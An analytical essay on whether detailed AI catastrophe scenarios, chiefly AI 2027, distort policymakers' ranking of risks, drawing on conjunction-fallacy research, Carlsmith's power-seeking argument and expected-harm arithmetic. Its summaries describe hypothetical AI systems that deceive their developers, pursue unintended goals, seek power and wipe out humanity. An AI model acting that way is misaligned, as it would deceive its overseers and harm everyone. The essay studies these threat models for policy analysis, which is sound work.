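# Do vivid, step-by-step AI catastrophe scenarios distort how policymakers rank risks?

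## What the question is and why AI 2027 raised it

A scenario is a story of one possible future, told as a series of events. Armies and oil companies have used scenarios for decades to think about situations they have never faced. In the past few years, a handful of writers have used them to describe, step by step, how the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Some of their readers are government officials, who have to decide which dangers to deal with first. Psychologists have shown that added detail can make an event seem more likely, even though it can never raise the event's actual probability. Critics therefore suspect that detailed stories of AI catastrophe lead officials to rank threats wrongly.

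### AI 2027

The best-known of these stories is *AI 2027*, which appeared on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI and had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, credits the first four with the content and Alexander with rewriting it "in an engaging style".

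The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out errands such as ordering food. It moves forward a few months at a time until 2027, then slows to one chapter a month. It follows OpenBrain, an American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent, both invented. OpenBrain builds a series of models, starting with Agent-1, mainly to speed up its own research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, copying it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. A month later 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are doing the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold. OpenBrain's safety researchers see Agent-3 lie less often as training goes on, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

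AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other, and AI systems with their own goals wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of AI, but a small group of technology executives and American officials ends up with most of the power. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is the clearest case, but an irreversible seizure of power by a few people could also count.

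The AI Futures Project explains on the website why *AI 2027* is so detailed. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," the team wrote, adding that the story was neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. They found most claims about the future too vague to be useful, and hoped that concrete ones would raise questions nobody had noticed and let people check later who had been right. They compared the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the whole draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which small groups act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

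Alexander was franker about the effect on readers in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where he hoped that the story would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. He also acknowledged that by the time of publication Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff in AI research had slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that his co-authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile case, meaning a future that moves faster than about four in five of those the team thought possible. In November 2025 the Project added a similar note to the website. The forecast covered a wide range of dates but the story gave only one, so a reader who remembers the story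 will probably remember 2027. How accurate its predictions have been so far is a separate matter, as is the objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the reviewers the team thanks, that such a long chain of events is improbable.

AI 2027 had many readers, some of them powerful. Congressional staffers had taken part in the tabletop exercises. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). The guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed a few days before in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

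In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. This time the group called the story "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kevin Frazier, who hosts a podcast on AI law, explained that the group calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by spelling out how it would work in practice. The group was now openly using a scenario to win support for a policy, so the influence of such scenarios on officials is a more pressing question than it was in 2025.

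### What it means for a policymaker to rank risks

A policymaker here is anyone whose decisions steer public attention, money or law, including ministers, legislators, regulators, senior civil servants and the staffers who draft memos. Few of them keep a numbered list of dangers, so their ranking shows in which hearings a committee holds, which office gets new staff and which bill reaches a vote. In *AI 2027*, the American government moves AI from fifth to second among its priorities after seeing Agent-2's hacking abilities. According to a footnote, first place always goes to whatever crisis is under way.

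AI poses many threats, which compete with one another for priority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is an official survey of them by an international group of experts. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the survey's three categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud and other crime, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability, which becomes dangerous when a power grid or a hospital depends on the system, to loss of control, the takeover described in AI 2027's race ending. Systemic risks include job loss. Biased decisions about loans, jobs or policing can fall into more than one category.

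Some of these risks are immediate harms, which AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and job loss. An AI takeover has not happened. Biological and cyber misuse fall between immediate harms and takeover, since they could be anything from a local crime to a mass-casualty attack.

Critics of catastrophe talk are usually concerned about AI's immediate harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), replied that good regulation has to deal with both, though he granted that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose. Some measures, such as testing models before release, serve several purposes, but ranking still matters because an inspector can't spend the same week on both bioweapons and loan algorithms.

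### The four links in the charge

The editors of *Nature* were advancing a version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI extinction draws concern away from immediate harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests that claim by examining the effects that critics blame on such talk, including increased hype and investment. For each effect, it considers whether it is real, whether the talk caused it, and, even if so, whether it would distract anyone from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment, for instance, is that ChatGPT attracted it and worry about extinction came afterwards.

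The charge against vivid scenarios needs the same treatment. It holds only if four things are true.

- **(a) Detail raises judged probability.** People who get a detailed account of how something happens must think it more likely than people who get a bare description. It matters which thing they think more likely. The path is the exact sequence that a scenario tells, and the outcome is the end result, which many other paths could also reach. An official who overrates the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 has made a harmless mistake if the official's estimate of takeover stays where it was.
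- **(b) Detail does this in stories of AI catastrophe.** Laboratory experiments tend to use a few sentences about an unfamiliar person or event. *AI 2027* runs to dozens of pages, many of its readers hold firm views already, and a reader who finds one step absurd may throw out the rest.
- **(c) The effect reaches officials and changes their ranking.** Vance's remark establishes that the story reached one very senior official. A changed ranking would have to show in budgets, staffing, laws or agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as persons, lists agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention among the questions that remain open.
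- **(d) The new ranking is worse than the one the officials would have had without the story.** Worse means nearer to misranking, which is placing one threat above another when the best available estimates of probability and harm say the reverse.

The charge therefore requires all four claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Probability theory and laboratory experiments bear on (a), and survey experiments with AI messages bear on (b). The evidence on (c) is what officials did after encountering such stories, and the evidence on (d) is forecasting records and older cases whose outcomes are known. Trials of debiasing methods bear on whether an official can read the story and avoid the error.

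Price's paper gives good reason not to take link (d) for granted. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might end the species. If he is right, takeover could deserve a high rank even at a probability far below a frightened reader's estimate, in which case the reader's error would not change the ranking. The standard objection is that a big enough imagined disaster would then justify anything, however unlikely it was. Price answers that the probabilities experts claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But his answer depends on those probabilities being sound, and a vivid story might have inflated them.

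### The case that stories correct a ranking

Defenders of scenarios have the opposite worry, that people neglect dangers they cannot picture. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener makes this argument in his talk *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, whose abstract is on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. There are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, so people overlook it, which Wiener calls the "unavailability heuristic". He adds mass numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow with the number of victims. On this account, people already rank such catastrophes too low, and a scenario helps by supplying the missing example.

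A little experimental evidence suggests that stories widen people's view of possible harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people given no story, people given a story, and people who also discussed the story interactively. Without a story, 79% of the harms people named fell into just three of 17 types, namely damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Entropy, used to measure how widely the answers were spread, was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one, and 3.7 with a story and discussion. An even spread across all 17 types would give about 4.1. Some types, such as political and civic harms, came up only in the discussion group. The experiment did not test how people ranked the harms, and naming more harms does not mean ranking them better.

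The historical case that people cite most often is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated them, concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination." Terrorism had ranked low before the attacks, and as far as the Commission could determine, no American polling organisation asked about it in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then, so an official who ranked threats by past deaths would have put it well down the list. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but a week earlier even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official who pressed hardest for action, had asked his superiors to imagine only hundreds of dead.

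The Commission's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) shows that several people had imagined the attack. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among the main possibilities but judged it unlikely, because it would give al Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of jailed allies. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic and too much of a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. The Commission complained that nobody went on to "flesh out and test those scenarios" and turn them into action, and it wanted the government to do so routinely. Brief mentions of the danger had not led anyone to act, which is fairly direct support for describing scenarios in detail. Kokotajlo's team say they are doing something close to this for AI.

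It is also a single case, and people single it out because the disaster happened. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. Any of those could have made a gripping story, and officials were right not to pursue most of them. The Commission opened its chapter by cautioning that hindsight makes the path events took easy to see and everything else harder to see.

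## How likely a chain of events is, and when an error changes a ranking

Suspicion of detailed stories starts from the conjunction rule, which is that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. If there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the chance of both rain and a train strike is lower than 30% unless rain guarantees a strike.

For a longer series of events the rule becomes a formula:

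P(A1 and A2 and ... An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × ... × P(An given all the earlier events)

"Given" means that each probability assumes the earlier events have already happened. If a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true, even though every step is likely. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%.

### The path and the outcome

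The 11% applies only to that path. Other paths may lead to the same outcome, and their probabilities add up. Suppose an AI takeover could happen in twenty ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 1% chance. The chance of a takeover is then 20%. A writer who describes one of the twenty in detail is describing a 1% event, but may be using it to argue that the total risk is 20%.

That sum depends on the 1% being right. People often say 1% when they mean "very unlikely", and if the true figure for each path is 0.1%, the chance of takeover is only 2%. Listing many paths can make the estimated probability of an outcome too high, just as breaking a path into many steps can make it too low.

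Every path to an AI takeover requires that somebody build an AI capable of one and that the AI pursue goals its makers did not intend. The theft of Agent-2 is not required. A takeover can't be more probable than the least probable step that every path needs, so an official who wants to judge how likely it is should look for those steps and ignore the rest.

### Marcus's criticism of AI 2027

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the story a "house of improbable longshots". It reminds him of the Linda problem, a psychological test in which many people think a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He supposes that the story requires eight critical events, gives each a 5% chance, which he thinks is generous, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. The chance of all eight happening is then 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about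 one in 26 billion. He concludes that the race ending, in which bioengineered pets replace humanity by 2035, has a probability "indistinguishable from zero". He also criticizes the team for not weighing any other scenarios, and points out that a delay in one step pushes back everything after it.

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, described the team's approach in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). On the big points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. For example, they picked one specific goal for the AI, which Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Once misaligned AIs are running everything, he said, the result is "overdetermined", and the bioweapon is just the method the team chose for the story. The part of the race ending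 that readers are most likely to remember is the AI killing everyone. Lifland put the chance of that below 50% even after a takeover by misaligned AI, though many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

Marcus is right about the path, and the team agrees with him. But his number is a poor guide to the chance of takeover in general, and it is so small mostly because he treats the steps as independent. If the first step keeps his 5% chance and each later step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.14%, about 36 million times his figure. Nobody knows whether 60% is correct, but some dependence is hard to deny, since automating AI research early would make the next advances easier. The 2035 deadline also matters, because a late step lowers the chance of takeover by 2035 but may barely change the chance by 2060.

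Lifland's term "overdetermined" applies only to the end of the story, after misaligned AIs have taken charge. Marcus mostly doubts the steps leading up to that point. He does not see how the companies would build the later agents, and he considers it far from certain that AIs would ever develop drives of their own and turn on people. Some of those steps are necessary on every path, so Lifland cannot answer Marcus by saying that the details were only illustrations.

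In the Linda problem, the mistake is to rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts. The authors did not make this mistake, because they rated their details as less likely than the general outcome. Experiments would have to test whether their readers made it.

Marcus's complaint about missing alternatives is stronger, because a story made of likely steps can still be unlikely. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely event will describe two uneventful years, although the chance of at least one extraordinary event is 52%. The AI Futures Project made a similar concession after a reader wrote a rival scenario in which outside events delay AI. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story made of the most likely events would include none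 of them, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance of at least one. Shocks like these are part of the reason the team's median date falls after 2027.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Marcus's calculation is an example of a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, named the multiple-stage fallacy. The critic divides an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. Yudkowsky's main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had got through four. On Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

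Yudkowsky thinks three errors produce the tiny number.

- **People forget to update.** Each stage needs a probability that assumes the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who know this tend to change their minds too little, because it's hard to imagine how surprised they would have been.
- **People forget other routes.** If there is another way to reach a stage, or to skip it, the product is too low.
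- **People avoid extreme numbers.** Few people will say 95%, even when 95% is right, so each extra stage drags the total down. A motivated sceptic can always add more stages.

A small example shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose three things have to go wrong, and the underlying technical problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who doesn't know which it is would correctly give each a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three go wrong is 36.5%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the other two much more likely.

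Multiplying is still the correct way to combine stages, and the word "fallacy" can become an excuse for ignoring them. Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a trap. That seems fair, since Silver's forecast is only one case and Yudkowsky chose it after Silver turned out to be wrong.

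### Carlsmith's chain

The best-known attempt to properly multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to AI takeover is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what gaining power would involve. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

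| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
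| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is more than a billion times Marcus's. Carlsmith's deadline is 35 years later, and his later premises depend on the earlier ones. His premises also don't name a company, spy or month, and each is broad enough to cover thousands of different stories.

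Carlsmith anticipated Yudkowsky's objections and discussed them. He admitted that he might not have updated his estimates for the later premises enough on the earlier ones being true. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such power-seeking scenarios. To check whether the number of premises was lowering the answer, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%. If six had been too many, the shorter version should have given a higher answer. It gave 4.6%, slightly lower than the original, though he warned that this was a weak test because he was by then so used to thinking in six premises.

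The 5% estimate is weak because it is sensitive to small changes in its premises. Raising the probability of each of the four middle premises by ten percentage points, which hardly anyone could confidently dispute, gives 10.4%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and he found that his own central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He also had doubts because the whole picture seemed to him "a very specific way things could go" and because most of the people he discussed it with already worried about it.

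### When a story should raise the estimate

A story can also raise a reader's estimate for a good reason, by showing a route that the reader had missed. Nick Tarleton argued this in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay about how extra details make predictions less likely. He imagined forecasters who think a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union very unlikely because they can't think of a cause. Then somebody mentions a Soviet invasion of Poland, and they realise that an invasion could well happen. This is new information to them, so they should think a break more likely. Tarleton called their original mistake "a massive failure of imagination", which is different from the mistake in the Linda problem.

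Suppose a reader gives AI takeover a 2% chance, then reads a story about a route they had never considered. If they decide that this route has a 1.5% chance and doesn't overlap with the others, their new estimate should be 3.5%. The story's characters, dialogue and dates should not raise it further. If the original 2% included a reserve for routes nobody had thought of, part of the 1.5% comes out of that reserve and the estimate rises by less. Some reserve is sensible, because no list of possibilities is sure to be complete. Marco Grossi (2025) calls this kind of problem state-space uncertainty and argues that it affects every estimate of AI doom.

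Stories may help most with dangers whose probability officials have rounded down to zero. Brookings (2020) lists this rounding among the weaknesses of cost-benefit analysis in national security. Before September 2001, raising the estimated probability of a suicide hijacking from zero to one in a thousand would have been an improvement, even if a story had prompted the change.

Working out the details can also lower an estimate. Lifland said that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which humanity got more than two or three months to make AI safe, but had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project argues that many policy proposals also fail when someone works through them in detail. But Lifland's team may just have run out of ideas, so its trouble writing a good ending is only weak evidence that no realistic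 one exists.

### When an exaggerated risk moves up the list

An official who overestimates a risk has not necessarily ranked it wrongly. Suppose the official ranks threats by expected harm, meaning probability times harm. Threat A really does belong below threat B, so pA × harmA is less than pB × harmB. A vivid story then makes the official think A is k times as likely as it is. A wrongly moves above B when

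k × pA × harmA > pB × harmB

Dividing both sides by pA × harmA gives the condition for misranking:

k > (pB × harmB) / (pA × harmA)

Exaggerating A can wrongly place it above B only if the ratio on the right is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, A belongs above B anyway.

In an invented example, an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion people has a 0.1% chance of happening this century, so its expected toll is 8 million deaths. A pandemic that somebody engineers with AI's help has a 5% chance of killing 400 million, so its expected toll is 20 million, which is 2.5 times as high. If a story doubles an official's estimate of the chance of takeover, the expected toll rises to 16 million and the pandemic still ranks first. If the story triples the estimate, the toll rises to 24 million and takeover wrongly ranks first.

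If B is instead a cyberattack on power grids with a 20% chance of killing 10,000 people, its expected toll is 2,000 deaths and the ratio is 0.00025. Takeover already belonged in first place before the official read the story, so a story that tripled the estimate, or multiplied it by a hundred, would not change the order. Price's argument that the worst disasters deserve attention even at low probabilities works because many comparisons are like this one.

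Misranking is therefore mainly a danger when two threats are close. A story can also raise the estimates for both. The AIs in the race ending kill people with a bioweapon, so a reader might also become more worried about engineered pandemics. If the estimate for B rises by a factor of m, the order flips only when k divided by m is greater than the ratio. Harm can be as hard to settle as probability. There is no agreed way to convert biased loan decisions into deaths, and the ratio depends on the conversion an official chooses. An official who divides a budget in proportion to expected harm will misspend money whenever k is above 1, even if the order is right.

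When a risk's probability is uncertain, ranking by expected harm also requires using the mean of the possible values. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warned that "means are misleading". He worked with premises whose probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of catastrophe was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. But a risk that is probably small can still have a high mean. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the mean is 5.9%, and about 85% of the expected deaths come from the unlikely case.

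### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The formula needs a true value for pA, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can supply one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on their site Normal Tech, they consider how a forecaster might justify a number. Car insurers use records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything like extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI takeover. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that governments need to be able to explain burdensome restrictions to the people affected.

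They also argue that a good track record wouldn't show that these forecasts are reliable. Suppose a forecaster is perfect except for never going below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, showing that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to estimate high. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters of AI risk. They recommend that governments choose policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, and reject restrictions on AI development.

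Price replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough and disputed numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. No large trials had settled the matter, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to make things worse.

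The reply is right that officials can't avoid the question. An official who refuses to give a number and funds pandemic defence first has still acted as if the ratio were above 1. But the objection seriously weakens any accusation of misranking. Narayanan and Kapoor cite forecasts of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 that range from close to zero to 12%, and with that spread it is very hard to show that a story pushed someone's estimate away from the truth. Officials can still work out the probability at which the order changes. In the power-grid example, takeover comes first if its probability is above one in 4 million, and nearly everyone in the debate would accept that it is. In the pandemic example, the threshold is 0.25%, and serious forecasters disagree about whether the probability is above it.

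## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination more probable than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested for it with the Linda problem. They described Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Most of the students (85%) chose the second.

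Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to see the rule. They changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57% still rated the combination higher. They asked which statement people would rather bet $10 on, and 56% chose the combination. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake. But training helped only when the two statements were presented that plainly. When they appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the combination above "bank teller".

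The description of Linda causes the trouble. When the researchers dropped it and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

The same paper also reports a study of foreign policy forecasts. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen in 1983. Everyone chose from nine values, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

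The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. These are geometric means, which suit numbers that differ by multiples. The event with the longer description was less probable, but its average estimate was more than three times as high. Two similar questions, one put to 245 students, gave smaller gaps in the same direction.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
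|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The study also avoids a common objection to the Linda problem. People who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and on that reading the popular answer is sensible. In Istanbul, each forecaster saw only one version. Those who judged the break alone saw no mention of an invasion, so they had no reason to read the question as "a break without an invasion".

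In this design, however, no single forecaster broke the conjunction rule, which applies to one person's beliefs. The violation appears only when the two groups are compared, which leaves open which group was wrong. The second group may have overestimated the probability because the scenario made a good story, or the first may have failed to think of Poland, which is the failure of imagination that Tarleton had in mind. If 0.47% was about right for the combination, the first group overlooked at least 70% of the chance of a break in relations.

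Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so a Soviet invasion can't have been a new idea to professional forecasters, but they could still have failed to think of it while filling in a form. The oil question supports this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller there because a big fall in oil consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. They didn't claim to know which group had erred, and wrote that people overestimate events that fit a pattern, underestimate events that don't, or both. Neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, but both groups had put the chance below one in 200, so the outcome is little help in deciding which group was more accurate.

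### Why a story seems likely

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to representativeness, or how well a thing matches the picture or model people have of it. They argue that when people are asked how probable something is, they answer the easier question of how well it fits. Linda's description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems a better match than "bank teller". When one group ranked the statements about Linda by probability and another ranked them by resemblance, the average ranks had a correlation of 0.98.

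A trait can seem to fit a group better than another trait that is more common in it. In one of their examples, 65% of students said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses voted Democratic than had divorced that often.

The Poland question works a little differently, because the invasion makes its effect easier to believe by giving people a cause, not by being typical of anything in particular. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second answer. When the researchers split the two facts between unrelated men, so that Mr F. had the heart attack and Mr G. was over 55, errors fell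 to 29%, although the facts were just as common as before.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about Mr P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. They ranked "killed one of his employees" as more likely when the sentence added that he did it to stop the man talking to the police. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader. Scenario writers spend a lot of time looking for causes that meet these conditions.

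Tversky and Kahneman applied the conjunction fallacy to scenarios themselves. They wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that using them as the main tool for judging probability "can be highly misleading". For example, a lawyer who fills in a guess about the motive can make a case more convincing while making it less likely to be true.

Other researchers accept that people make these errors but doubt the explanation. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) cite a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that included questions about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on invented planets, for whom nobody has a stereotype. People made the mistake just as often on these questions as on ones like the Linda problem, provided the parts of the conjunction were equally probable.

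Costello and Watts think that people reason roughly by the laws of probability but with random errors. In their model a person recalls a sample of past events, counts how many were of the right kind, and misreads each one with a small probability d. The average estimate for an event A is then

(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

If d is 5%, an event with a true probability of 1% gets an average estimate of 5.9%, and an event with a true probability of 0.1% gets 5.1%. These averages are so close that random variation will often make the estimate for the rarer event higher. This explains well why mistakes are common with some events and rare with others. It explains the Istanbul result less well, because in the original version of the model the average estimate for a combination can't exceed the average for one of its parts, and in Istanbul it did. That version also can't produce error rates above 50%, so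 Costello and Watts extended it to cover higher rates.

### What people take "probable" to mean

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer thought researchers had made far too much of the Linda problem. One of their examples was Nancy Kanwisher, who argued in 1989 that the conjunction fallacy might lie behind flawed arguments about American security policy. Kanwisher thought strategists had given too much weight to extreme scenarios and too little to "less flashy but more likely ones". Critics make a very similar charge against AI catastrophe scenarios.

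Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, replied that most people don't hear "probable" as a mathematical term. In conversation, listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. The conjunction rule gives the answer without the description of Linda, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful, such as "plausible". Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom chose the combination. They then had the students explain the question to an imaginary foreigner without using the word "probability". Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility".

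If this is right, people should do better once they have already used the description. In a second study, students first rated how typical Linda was of bank tellers, feminists and feminist bank tellers, and then ranked the statements by probability. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, it fell from 82% to 27%.

The biggest improvement came from asking about numbers of people. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. None of the students made the mistake. Across earlier and new studies, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked statements by probability and 17% when they estimated numbers. Somewhat less than half of that difference seems to come from estimating instead of ranking. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar improvement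 with heart attacks, where the error rate dropped from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men instead of what percentage.

In those number studies, each person answered both questions, which makes the rule easier to notice. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky gave the two questions to separate groups, and the error returned even with numbers. Hertwig replied that "and" is ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean a larger group than bank tellers.

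The two sides then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested Hertwig's clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", against plain "and" on separate groups. In the first experiment, students also estimated the number of high school teachers. Of 100 women like Linda, they guessed on average that 25 were bank tellers and 40 were feminist bank tellers, whichever wording they read. The second experiment left out the teachers. The average guess for feminist bank tellers was then 22 with the clearer wording, almost the same as the 21 for bank tellers, but still 30 with plain "and". In the third experiment, which added five categories, the error returned with both wordings. Kahneman thought that comparing categories pushes people towards judging by fit. Hertwig interpreted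 the results differently, and they published without agreeing.

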